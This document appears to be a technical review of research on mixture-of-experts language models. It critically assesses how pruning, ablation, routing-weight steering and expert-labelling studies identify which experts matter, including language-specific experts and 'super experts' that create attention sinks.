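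This procedure masks the router's top-ranked experts separately for each token, rather than removing any expert from the model. It masks even a rarely used expert whenever that expert ranks at the top. The test therefore concerns the router's preferences on single tokens, not how often it uses each expert. The developers also didn't test masking the same number of active experts from the bottom of the selection, which would show whether the top choices matter more than the others.

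The same paper describes a simpler test of a heavily used expert. The developers switched off the shared expert, which has a utilisation rate of 100%, and let the router select an eighth expert to keep the amount of computation constant. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which corresponds to cutting the probability of the right token by about 45%. The model plainly needs the shared expert. However, every other part of the model had trained with that expert's output present on every token, so the result doesn't show that a routed expert with a rate of 20% matters more than one with a rate of 5%.

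### An audit one token at a time

Pruning removes many experts at once and gives one score for the whole model, so it is hard to tell whether a statistic identified the important experts or only avoided disastrous removals. Engmann and colleagues therefore tested the statistics at single token positions in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Let $A_t$ be the set of routed experts active at position t, and let $\Delta L_e^{(t)}$ be the increase in loss at that position from zeroing expert e's output. They call a metric m causally valid at the token level if, among the experts in $A_t$, a higher m(e) predicts a larger $\Delta L_e^{(t)}$.

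The audit covers four metrics, each computed beforehand over a whole corpus: utilisation rate, activation norm, mean routing weight, and the standard deviation of the expert's activations. At each of 200 positions, Engmann and colleagues ranked the active experts by one metric. They recorded the change in loss from zeroing the top-ranked expert alone, then from zeroing the bottom-ranked expert alone. If the metric is valid, the change should be reliably larger for the top-ranked expert. They repeated this for every metric at five layers of each model, giving 60 combinations of metric, layer and model, or cells.

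Engmann and colleagues report each result as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A d of 0.2 usually counts as small. Twenty tests per model at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm even if no metric worked. They therefore divided the threshold by 20 (the Bonferroni correction) and required p < 0.0025 from a t-test. They also required a matching result from a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size so that a few extreme values can't determine the outcome.

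No cell met both conditions, and every effect was below d = 0.23. (The abstract on the workshop's website gives the limit as 0.17, which the largest effect exceeds.) As a positive control, Engmann and colleagues replaced the corpus-wide metric with the routing weight at the token being tested. In OLMoE's last layer, this gave d = 0.231 with p = 0.0013. They take this as proof that the audit had enough statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect. If so, the metrics failed because they don't predict importance.

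### How sensitive was the audit?

The control looks much less decisive beside the strongest cell that the audit dismisses as noise:

| | Control: routing weight at the token, OLMoE's last layer | Activation standard deviation, Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | 0.231 | 0.222 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.09 to 0.37 | 0.08 to 0.36 |
| p from t-test | 0.0013 | 0.002 |
| p from Wilcoxon test | 0.019 | 0.036 |
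| Corrected threshold | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Verdict in the paper | signal | noise |

The thresholds differ because the control involved only five tests per model. Both results pass their own threshold on the t-test. On the Wilcoxon test, both miss it but would pass an ordinary threshold of 0.05. So neither threshold separates the Qwen cell from the control on the Wilcoxon test. If the result has to meet the corrected threshold, the control fails as well, and if 0.05 is enough, the Qwen cell is a second signal.

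The control passed in only one of the 15 layers tested. If that pass was noise, there is no evidence that the audit had the power to detect anything. If it was a real signal, the audit can sometimes detect an effect of about 0.23 but could still have missed smaller ones. Under the usual assumptions, a t-test on 200 positions needs an observed d of about 0.22 to reach p < 0.0025. A metric with a true effect of 0.1 would pass about 5% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 1,500 positions.

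The audit's own numbers hint at small effects of this kind. These are averages over the 15 cells for each metric:

| Metric | Average d | Positive cells |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rate | 0.03 | 10 of 15 |
| Mean routing weight | 0.01 | 8 of 15 |
| Activation norm | 0.06 | 14 of 15 |
| Activation standard deviation | 0.06 | 12 of 15 |
| Control: routing weight at the token | 0.08 | 13 of 15 |

Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent across layers, as one would expect from metrics with no effect. That description fits utilisation rate and mean routing weight, but the activation norm's signs are too consistent for it. A fair coin tossed 15 times has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of coming up heads at least 14 times. Those odds overstate the evidence, since the cells may not be fully independent and the activation norm is the most consistent of four metrics. On average,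 the activation norm did almost as well as the control.

Small effects are even harder to find because most removals change almost nothing and a few change a lot. Suppose that removing one expert raises the loss by 2 nats at one position in a hundred and has no effect elsewhere, while removing its rival never raises the loss. The d is then only 0.1, and 13% of samples of 200 positions would contain none of the affected positions. The Wilcoxon test would almost never detect the difference, because it gives little weight to the few extreme values that make the expert worth keeping. A disagreement between the two tests is therefore weak evidence that a cell is noise.

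Even so, the metrics are not good guides to which expert matters more for a single token. If the differences followed a bell curve, the higher-ranked expert would matter more at about 52% of positions for a d of 0.06 and 59% for a d of 0.22. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are wide and say they claim only that there is no reliably positive effect. That claim is better supported than the one about power.

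The audit is narrow in other ways too. All the text came from encyclopedia articles, whereas pruning most reduced performance on code and maths. Each test removed one expert at one position and measured the loss only at that position. Engmann and colleagues point out that the result may not hold for Mixtral, which has eight large experts per layer, because the three models tested are small and have at least 60 routed experts per layer.

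### When almost any choice is harmless

If the usual statistics can't identify important experts, it is odd that pruning works at all. Engmann and colleagues explain it by redundancy. In OLMoE, they removed more and more of the eight active experts at one layer, starting with the highest routing weight, and averaged the rise in loss over 500 positions:

| Layer (counting from 0) | One expert removed | Four removed | Seven removed |
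|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

Removing seven experts in layer 9 raises the loss about as much as removing one in the last layer. Layers 10 to 14 were not tested, so it isn't clear where removing experts starts to do more damage. Even in layer 9, removing seven experts is not harmless for every token. At one position in twenty, it raised the loss by about 0.7 nats or more, which at least halves the probability of the right token.

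Other experiments also found considerable redundancy. According to *Ban&Pick*, using five experts per token instead of six left DeepSeek-V2-Lite's Winogrande accuracy unchanged. *Towards Efficient Mixture of Experts* (He and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mixtral kept over 92% of its performance with 77% less memory after the researchers dropped whole layers or blocks and compressed the remaining experts. In *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026), researchers removed an expert they had associated with a concept, such as religion or clock times, on prompts where the router had selected it. This did not reliably impair the model's handling of the concept more than removing a matched control expert did, possibly because the rest of the model compensated.

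With this much redundancy, an engineer can delete the least-used quarter of a model's experts and see little damage, even if use is unrelated to how much an expert matters. Deleting a random quarter might have worked equally well. The tie between the criteria on Qwen3-30B-A3B looks like such a case.

But Engmann and colleagues go further and conclude that redundancy makes most selection criteria interchangeable. The deletions by Liu and colleagues contradict this in two of the same model families. They removed only an eighth of the experts, with scores from web text, and tested grade-school maths:

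| Model | Unpruned | Frequency | Mean activation norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 68% | 28% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 61% | 7% | 58% |

These were instruction-tuned versions, but the more important difference is probably the extent of the damage. The progressive ablation left the other 15 layers intact, and the model had to predict only one token. A pruned model lacks experts in every layer and has to write a whole solution, in which one early mistake can spoil the rest. The choice of which experts to remove can therefore matter a great deal in a pruned model, even if it hardly matters for one layer and one token.

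### From one token to a whole text

The audit could even be right that utilisation says nothing about an expert's importance at a token, and ranking experts by use could still be sensible. Liu and colleagues provide the arithmetic. When an engineer deletes expert i, the router brings in a replacement and rescales the other routing weights. If one ignores those adjustments, the total change in the layer's output over a text is about

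$$D_i = \sum_{t \,:\, i \in S_t} g_i(x_t)\,\lVert E_i(x_t) \rVert = n_i \times \text{(REAP score of } i\text{)},$$

where $S_t$ is the set of experts selected for token t and $n_i$ is the number of tokens that select expert i. The shortcut is a good one. Liu and colleagues also computed the change with the adjustments included, and the two rankings mostly agreed on about 95% of the experts to delete, and on about 85% in the worst case. The quantity is still a change in the layer's output, which need not harm the prediction.

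The formula multiplies the number of uses by an average size per use. The audit compares two experts active at the same position and counts each once, so by design it ignores how often each is used. Suppose that removing either of two experts raises the loss by 0.02 nats per use, but the router selects one for 20% of tokens and the other for 5%. At positions where both are active, the audit would show no difference between them. Over the whole text, removing the first raises the loss by 0.004 nats per token and removing the second by 0.001, so deleting the less used expert is the better choice.

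Small effects per token also add up over a text, even when 200 positions are too few to reveal them. An appendix to the audit has some evidence from averages over a corpus. The experts in Qwen1.5-MoE that added more to the residual stream also tended to have more influence on the model's output scores, with rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.39 in four of the five layers tested.

The relevance of a total depends on the text it is computed over. On a web crawl, load balancing keeps the differences in $n_i$ fairly small, and the experts with the lowest counts may include the ones that the model needs for code. On code, those experts have high counts, so pruning by frequency keeps them. Liu and colleagues scored OLMoE's experts on programming exercises and deleted a quarter of them. The model's score on coding problems stayed at 34% when they chose experts by frequency, but fell to 24% when they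 used the mean activation norm, which ignores how often an expert is used. Frequency therefore carried information that the size of an expert's output did not.

Measuring expert use on text that matches the task is not always enough to choose which experts to prune. Qwen3-Coder-480B still collapsed under frequency pruning. Pruning half the experts means removing some that handle a fair share of the relevant tokens. Which of those the model can lose depends on what each one contributes per use and on the neurons inside it, since Zhou and colleagues found that different domains use different neurons of the same expert.

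## Do interventions confirm the roles that experts are given?

Pruning shows which experts a model can do without, but not what any of them does. To confirm that an expert closes brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics) or handles Swahili, researchers have to change that expert, see a change in the matching behaviour, and check that other behaviour stays roughly the same. Published tests of such roles range from measurements on an unaltered model to ablations with proper controls. The more demanding tests have mostly confirmed roles tied to languages.

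### Labels based on what an expert adds

Herbst and colleagues labelled experts based on how much they add to the residual stream, not how often the router selects them. They ran three models on two million tokens of mixed text, split into 32-token snippets. For each expert, they scored every snippet by the expert's largest single contribution in it. A language model then read 20 of the expert's 40 top-scoring snippets, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence description of the expert's role.

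To check a description, the language model had to distinguish ten more of the expert's top snippets from ten that belonged to other experts in the layer. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which counts both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. That is good for descriptions of at most a dozen words, but the description and the check both rely on only the expert's 40 highest peaks, while an OLMoE expert processes 250,000 of two million tokens on average.

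Even the peaks can mislead. For one expert in OLMoE's layer 11, "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 snippets, and the description mentioned only abbreviations. But the expert also completed file paths, web addresses and ordinary words such as "jungle".

Herbst and colleagues also compared what goes into an expert with what comes out. They grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters of similar words and computed how an expert's words were spread over the clusters (P) and how the layer's words were spread on average (Q). The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

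$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q),$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The score is 0 if the expert matches the layer average and 1 if the two have no clusters in common. For routing specialisation, they used the tokens that the router sends to the expert, and for functional specialisation, the tokens that the expert's output promotes. With 5,000 clusters, three OLMoE experts scored as follows:

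| Expert | Description | Routing | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | closes LaTeX maths environments | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | rules and statistics in role-playing games | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | names and places from non-Western cultures | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The router mostly sends the role-playing expert common words like "and", "of" and "into", but the expert's output promotes "raid", "spell" and "DR" (short for damage reduction). Its input tokens alone would suggest that it handles grammar. The names expert has distinctive inputs and varied outputs. On closer inspection, Herbst and colleagues concluded that it responds to spelling patterns inside names rather than to places or cultures, so its label was partly wrong.

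Part of the gap between the two scores exists because the routing score ignores context. It counts an "and" in a discussion of wizards the same as an "and" in a recipe. The router may send "and" to the expert mainly in gaming text, which a count by document type could have revealed.

Herbst and colleagues also argue that late experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad domains, because functional scores are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. This trend is weaker evidence than it looks, and the individual cases support the claim better. Splitting a cluster in two can raise the divergence but never lower it, so almost any expert with an uneven output would show the same trend. Their clusterings don't nest exactly, so the increase is very likely but not guaranteed.

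The paper also gives evidence for treating experts as coherent units. A classifier that reads a single neuron recognised concepts such as "inside a LaTeX fraction" more reliably in mixtures of experts than in dense models. But for each concept, the researchers kept the best result from 1,024 experts in OLMoE and from only 32 layers in the dense OLMo-7B, so OLMoE had many more chances of a good match.

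### A test that leaves the model unaltered

Herbst and colleagues tested whether the descriptions predict what experts do on new text, using ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers. For each expert, a language model used the description to write 20 test cases, which the researchers checked by hand. Each case had a trigger word, at which the expert should be active, and a target word that it should promote. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers then ranked all the experts in the layer by how strongly their output vectors pointed towards the target word.

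In most cases, the expert ranked among the top eight. First place would be good evidence for the label, but the reported majority also includes experts ranked second through eighth. OLMoE selects eight experts per token, and the other 56 contribute exactly zero. Any selected expert that favours the target word at all therefore ranks in the top eight, so this ranking shows little more than that the router selected the expert.

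On test cases written for other experts, the router left a given expert out 80% of the time. Herbst and colleagues take this as a sign of selectivity, but OLMoE's router leaves out an average expert on 87.5% of tokens, so 80% is no better than chance if they recorded selection only at the trigger word. The router also consistently selected each expert on the test cases written for it. This result is more informative, because it means that the experts' descriptions predict routing on text that wasn't used to label them.

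This test changes nothing in the model, although the paper calls it causal. It also measures only an expert's direct effect on the prediction of a word, which later layers could amplify or cancel. Herbst and colleagues themselves recommend checking labels with ablations.

### Raising and lowering routing weights

In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish "domain experts", which they find from routing, from "driver experts", which they find by disturbing the router.

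An expert's domain score is (1 − H) × A, where A is the share of a domain's tokens for which the router selects the expert, and H is the average of −p ln p, with p being the expert's routing weight. Since −p ln p never exceeds 0.37, 1 − H always lies between 0.63 and 1, and the score mostly follows the selection rate. The formula doesn't compare domains, so an expert that is selected often in every domain scores high in all of them. The paper also defines a high score as the sign of a domain expert, but treats a low score as the sign when discussing its results.

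To find drivers, Hu and colleagues added a disturbance of size one to a layer's router scores and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. They describe this as perturbing one expert, but their formula adds a vector to the whole layer's scores, and they don't specify that only one entry changes. Even if only one did, the softmax would shift the weights of the other selected experts, and another expert might drop out of the top k. The measured effect therefore combines all these changes. The measure also doesn't distinguish changes that improve the prediction from changes that worsen it.

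They then multiplied the router scores of domain or driver experts by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8 and tested the model on three tasks: naming the emotion in lines from the television series *Friends*, solving grade-school maths problems, and answering the MMLU exam. Accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Task | Model | Domain raised | Driver raised | Domain lowered | Driver lowered |
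|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Mixtral | +3.2 | +5.5 | −7.3 | −8.3 |
| Emotions | DeepSeekMoE | +1.6 | +3.6 | −5.5 | −9.3 |
| Emotions | Qwen1.5-MoE | +1.2 | +3.0 | −7.2 | −11.0 |
| Maths | Mixtral | +2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 | −4.9 |
| Maths | DeepSeekMoE | +2.1 | +2.1 | −3.3 | −8.8 |
| Maths | Qwen1.5-MoE | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −6.1 |
| MMLU | Mixtral | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| MMLU | DeepSeekMoE | +1.1 | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.6 |
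| MMLU | Qwen1.5-MoE | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

Lowering driver experts did clearly more damage than lowering domain experts on maths in all three models, and on emotions in DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. For Mixtral on emotions, the paper's results table and text disagree. In the table, accuracy falls from 51.4% to 44.1% with domain experts lowered and to 43.1% with drivers lowered, while the text swaps the two lower figures. The table fits the paper's conclusion that drivers matter more, but the difference is only one point either way. On MMLU, lowering domain experts did more damage than lowering drivers in DeepSeekMoE, and very slightly more in Qwen1.5-MoE.

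Another oddity is that raising domain experts and raising driver experts gave maths scores identical to four decimal places in all three models. Either the two methods picked the same experts, or one row of the results was copied by mistake.

The main weakness is that Hu and colleagues report no results for randomly chosen experts. Lowering the scores of any set of experts used equally often might have reduced accuracy as much. The test is also close to circular for drivers, because the researchers chose these experts for their influence on the output and then showed that they influence accuracy. The gains from raising experts' scores are harder to explain this way, since arbitrary changes to a trained router seldom help. In most cases, these gains were also larger than those from retraining the routers in the last three layers. But multiplying a negative score by 1.2 lowers it, so the same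 operation could promote some experts and demote others.

The results support the claim that the weights of frequently selected experts affect performance on a task. They don't show that those experts are specific to the task, because Hu and colleagues did not test the model on emotions after lowering the maths experts' weights.

### Removing one expert from a very small model

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, isolated single experts much more cleanly, in models that they built for the purpose. The models have about 80 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, and 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert is as small as an expert can be. With h for the hidden state, w for the routing weight, and d and u for two learned vectors, it adds

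$$\Delta h = w \; u \; \mathrm{SiLU}(d \cdot h)$$

to the hidden state. SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns very negative ones into nearly zero. In other words, each expert is a single neuron with its own place in the router.

Each expert has a single output direction, u, so the words that u makes more likely show the expert's possible effect. One expert promotes "before", "after" and "prior", and another promotes London, Paris and Berlin. Ternovtsii and Bilak describe their experts as having a single meaning "by construction", but one direction can promote words from several categories. When they inspected all 8,192 experts, only about 15% had top words from one clear category, and another 65% had moderately mixed words.

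One test used the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" and removed the expert with the highest routing weight in one layer at a time. Removing that expert in layer 6 cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%, which would raise the loss by about 1.4 nats if "brain" were the correct word. This was the largest effect reported for any single removal, so it doesn't show how much a typical expert matters. The expert was also chosen by its routing weight on that prompt, which is a more specific guide than routing counts over a whole corpus.

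They next blocked the router from choosing an expert with a known label. Blocking a time expert lowered the probability of time words by 34% on suitable prompts, and blocking a geography expert lowered the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking an expert for numbers or one for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose either on the test prompts. Even a correct label for an expert's output can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of removing that expert.

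Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control. The router uses about 12 of the 1,024 experts per token, so a random one would be inactive about 99% of the time. A fairer comparison would have blocked another expert that was active on the same prompt.

The best evidence comes from a test that replaced the geography expert's output vector but left the routing unchanged. The probability of place names fell by 46% on geographical prompts and did not change on others. Because the intervention altered only that vector, the effect must come from the expert's output.

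Their steering results are more dramatic but less specific. Shifting a token's position in the router's space towards the time expert raised the probability of time words from 17% to 49% at the chosen strength. Over 44 varied prompts, the median increase was 321%. However, the shift changes the token's similarity to every expert in the layer. When they steered towards a time expert and a geography expert in the same layer at once, the effects interfered, and the increase for time words fell from 567% to 41%. When the experts were in different layers, the effects were nearly additive.

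These experiments show that an expert can have a specific role and that reading its output can reveal that role. They provide much less evidence about standard experts, which each have hundreds of neurons. Zhou and colleagues found that different domains use different neurons within an expert, so removing a standard expert is more like removing several hundred of these tiny experts together. Ternovtsii and Bilak don't claim that their results carry over to larger models or larger experts.

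### Experts for particular languages

Languages allow a better test of routing counts because researchers can compare translations of the same passage. The subject stays the same, so differences in expert use must come from the language. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, using Qwen3-30B-A3B and 900 reading exercises in each of ten languages.

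In each layer, they listed the 15 experts that the router selected most often for each language. They added up each expert's selection rates over the ten languages and called it exclusive to a language if that language made up more than 40% of the sum. Equal use would give 10%. Such experts were common in early and late layers and rare in the middle. (The word "exclusive" is a little strong, since other languages can still account for more than half of the sum.)

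They then prevented the router from selecting a language's exclusive experts in five early, five middle or five late layers. They gave the model maths problems in that language and recorded how many it solved and how often it answered in the right language:

| Language | Solved, unchanged | Solved, early layers masked | Solved, middle layers masked | Right language, unchanged | Right language, late layers masked |
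|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 55% | 7% | 48% | 91% | 86% |
| Bengali | 85% | 54% | 84% | 98% | 25% |
| French | 86% | 87% | 86% | 88% | 4% |
| German | 89% | 86% | 90% | 86% | 12% |
| Chinese | 90% | 84% | 90% | 95% | 89% |
| English | 93% | 92% | 92% | 99% | 99% |

With the late French experts masked, the model still solved about as many maths problems but hardly ever answered in French. In a translation test, masking them cut the share of output in French from 91% to 13%. These experts seem to matter for choosing French words and not for doing the maths.

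As a control, Chen and colleagues masked the experts of one language and tested the model on the others. Masking the early Swahili experts lowered Swahili accuracy by 48 points, while masking the early experts of German, English, Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese lowered it by only 2 to 7 points, so the damage depended heavily on which experts they masked. But masking the early Bengali experts lowered Swahili accuracy by 20 points, and masking the early Swahili experts lowered Bengali accuracy by 12 points. Some of these "exclusive" experts are evidently important for both languages, an effect that averaging over the other languages largely hides.

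The late layers are not perfectly separate either. Masking the late German experts reduced the share of Chinese maths answers written in Chinese from 95% to 68%, although the translation test showed no such effect. The paper's tables also give different figures for how much Swahili accuracy fell when Chen and colleagues masked the late Swahili experts, 34 points in one place and 24 in another.

The control doesn't match the number of masked experts, which could affect the comparison between languages. The main text reports the most exclusive experts for English and Chinese, while an appendix reports the most for Swahili and Bengali. If the appendix is right, masking may have hurt Swahili and Bengali more partly because it removed more of their experts. The small effect in the middle layers is also less informative than it seems, because few experts there counted as exclusive, so masking them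 removed little.

### Steering other languages towards English

To try to improve the model, Chen and colleagues next raised the router scores of middle-layer experts that English and Chinese both used often, with a larger boost for those that the chosen source language used more. Average accuracy on maths problems in six other languages rose from 80.8% to 82.7% with English as the source, and to 81.5% with Chinese. The same change in early or late layers lowered accuracy by about one point.

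All the scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which suggests 125 questions per language. If so, English steering added 14 correct answers across 750 questions, nine of them in Swahili, and Chinese steering added five. Chen and colleagues report results at the steering strength that worked best on this test, which favours lucky results. They link the gains to similarity between languages, but German gained no correct answers from English steering and only one from Chinese steering.

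Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* that models route other languages most like English in the middle layers, and that they tend to understand a language better when its routing there is closer to English. The correlation between divergence from English routing and reading accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers and between −0.40 and −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b's. These correlations could arise simply because models see more text in some languages, which would improve both routing and comprehension.

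To test for a causal link, Bandarkar and colleagues looked for experts that the router selects much more often on English maths or medical text than on general English text. They then raised these experts' scores while the model answered questions in other languages. The gentler version adds half the standard deviation of the layer's router scores to the expert's score. The stronger one sets the score to the layer's maximum, so that the router almost always selects the expert. Average accuracy over the languages other than English changed as follows:

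| Model | Maths experts raised | Maths accuracy | Medical experts raised | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4% → 78.0% | 23 | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5% → 58.9% | 2 | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 68.9% → 71.5% | 6 | 63.8% → 64.5% |

Across the ten languages and three models, maths accuracy rose in 22 of 30 cases and fell in five. The changes ranged from a gain of 9.6 points for Swahili in gpt-oss-20b to a loss of 4.4 for Thai in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Accuracy in English fell slightly in all three models. This fits the explanation that the router already uses these experts enough in English and too little in other languages. If using them more improved maths accuracy regardless of language, it should have risen in English too.

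Most other interventions failed. Bandarkar and colleagues could not improve the models by switching experts off. They report that steering layers slightly outside the middle zone lowered performance, as did random changes to the router, but give no figures for either. Switching off maths and medical experts did little harm in the early and late layers but a lot in the middle. Switching off experts for languages other than English did a lot of harm in the early and late layers but little in the middle. These opposite patterns are better evidence of separate roles than the small gains are, because general damage to the model would not produce them.

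They also tuned the choice of experts and the steering strength for each model and task, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new questions. And they give too much weight to the finding that no expert specialised in both a task and a language. In gpt-oss-20b, they found 9 maths experts and 63 language experts among 768. Two random sets of those sizes would share no expert almost half the time. The other models also had no overlap, which adds some support, but the crossed pattern is more convincing.

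### When counts pointed to the right experts

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) uses two controls that would have strengthened most of these studies. For each question, the researchers identify between 1 and 25 experts to switch off. The first control is to switch off random sets of the same size, to see whether losing that many experts breaks the model. The second is to switch off the experts identified for one question while asking a different one. If the model fails just as often, those experts serve a broader purpose than that one fact. Chen and colleagues ran something close to the second control by masking one language's experts and testing another, and Hu and colleagues ran neither.

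*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) has the most demanding design. It tested a model that selects 8 of 128 experts per token. The researchers used routing to group experts into families and wrote down each family's supposed role before removing any experts. A family passed only if removing it did more harm than removing the same number of randomly chosen experts, and if the removal harmed the family's own capability while sparing the others.

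Only a family of experts for Arabic clearly passed. The experts that received the most routing weight were redundant, and families that the router strongly preferred for one capability also mattered for others. As in the audit by Engmann and colleagues, heavy use did not indicate which experts were important.

Selection counts were the best guide to where to intervene when researchers compared two closely matched kinds of text, such as a passage and its translation. A high selection rate on its own was much less informative. For counts to be a good guide, the feature being studied probably also needs to affect most tokens. Almost every word of a French answer is French, but much of a chemistry answer consists of ordinary words.

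Even for languages, routing counts only identified candidate experts. Masking experts with the same kind of routing preference ruined comprehension in early layers, changed the language of the answer in late layers, and did almost nothing in middle layers. Bandarkar and colleagues used differences in routing between languages to help choose which layers to steer, but they needed experiments to learn that boosting the experts in those layers helped and switching them off did not.

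## How can removing an expert mislead too?

Removing an expert can show that a model needs it without showing what the model needs it for. A model may fail at maths after losing an expert that doesn't do maths, as happened in the most dramatic case so far.

### Three experts out of 6,144

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed three "super experts", their name for the few experts that are vital to a model, from the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 42.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but only from 79.3% to 72.5% on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. When they removed ten super experts from the more than 15,000 experts in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, its score on the 2024 AIME maths competition dropped from 79% to zero. Removing the same number of random experts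 made almost no difference in either model.

*What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the effect in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests was 8.9 points lower after removing the model's two super experts than after removing two other experts from the same layers. Deleting a well-chosen half of all 1,664 routed experts lowered average accuracy by only 6.0 points.

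The scores for Qwen3 seem to suggest that the three experts specialise in maths, but the tests have different floors. Guessing gets about half of PIQA's two-option questions right and almost none of GSM8K's. The last column below corrects for this by giving the share of the margin above guessing that the model lost:

| Test | Guessing | Unchanged | Super experts removed | Random experts removed, same layers | Margin lost |
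|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 25% | 59.6% | 39.3% | 59.5% | 59% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0% | 89.6% | 42.4% | 89.6% | 53% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 25% | 77.8% | 56.0% | 77.8% | 41% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 50% | 70.6% | 62.1% | 70.9% | 41% |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | 50% | 79.3% | 72.5% | 79.4% | 23% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25% | 79.5% | 76.1% | 79.6% | 6% |

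By this measure, a test of everyday common sense suffered more than maths. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral, at least one other test also lost a larger share than GSM8K. Su and colleagues single out mathematical reasoning as especially affected, but they divide each drop by the raw score, which makes tests on which guessing scores well look robust.

DeepSeek-R1 also failed outside maths. Its score on a programming test fell to zero as well, and its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 71.5% to 5%, far below the 25% that guessing would give. The model had stopped giving usable answers. On nearly every problem in another maths test, it repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

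### A place to put unused attention

The explanation involves the attention sublayers, each of which contains many attention heads that determine how much a token draws on each earlier token. A head scores every available position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. A head that matches closing brackets to opening ones has nothing to match on most tokens, but its weights still have to add up to one. The usual account is that models learn to put the unused weight on a token that carries little information, typically the first. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, report that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads.

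Suppose an attention head can attend to the first token and nine others, none of them relevant. If the first token scores 6 and the others score 0, the first gets 97.8% of the weight and each of the others gets 0.24%. The first token is then an attention sink, and heads copy very little from a sink, so this head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If the first token's score drops to 0, every token gets 10%, and the head adds a blend of information from irrelevant tokens.

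In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three super experts create the sink:

1. In layers 1, 2 and 3 (counting from 0), the router gives one expert an exceptionally high score on the first token. On other tokens, it spreads its scores much more evenly.
2. On the first token, each of these experts outputs an enormous number. The largest outputs of the three are 744, 540 and 430, while no other expert in the model exceeds 64. All three write to the same one of the hidden state's 2,048 entries.
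3. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the enormous value persists through nearly all of them.
4. Before each attention sublayer, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size. With one entry so large, all the others become tiny, and the first token looks much the same whatever the text.
5. Attention heads in later layers give this token a high score but copy very little from it.

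When Su and colleagues removed the three experts, the enormous values disappeared and attention to the first token fell by about 90%. Removing a single critical weight from each expert was enough to make the model repeat itself. The same experts stood out on English, Chinese, maths, code, legal and medical text, in both the base model and its later versions, whereas an expert that specialised in maths should respond differently to maths than to other text.

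The details of steps 4 and 5 come from Llama-2-7B, a dense model, so they may differ somewhat in Qwen3. It's also uncertain whether the missing sink causes the wrong answers. One could test this by removing the experts and then writing the enormous value back into the first token's hidden state. If the model recovered, the experts' other outputs would matter little.

Su and colleagues also suggest that super experts help a model recognise where a text ends. In Llama-3.2-1B, another dense model, features linked to the corresponding weights respond to the end-of-text marker. But markers with little meaning of their own often serve as sinks, so this may be the same effect.

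### How counts miss a super expert

A model can depend on an expert for one token per text without this being apparent from the expert's utilisation rate. If the expert processed only the first token of every 2,048-token text, its rate would be 0.05%, against an average of 6.25% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If it processed ordinary tokens too, its one vital use per text might raise the rate only from 6.20% to 6.25%.

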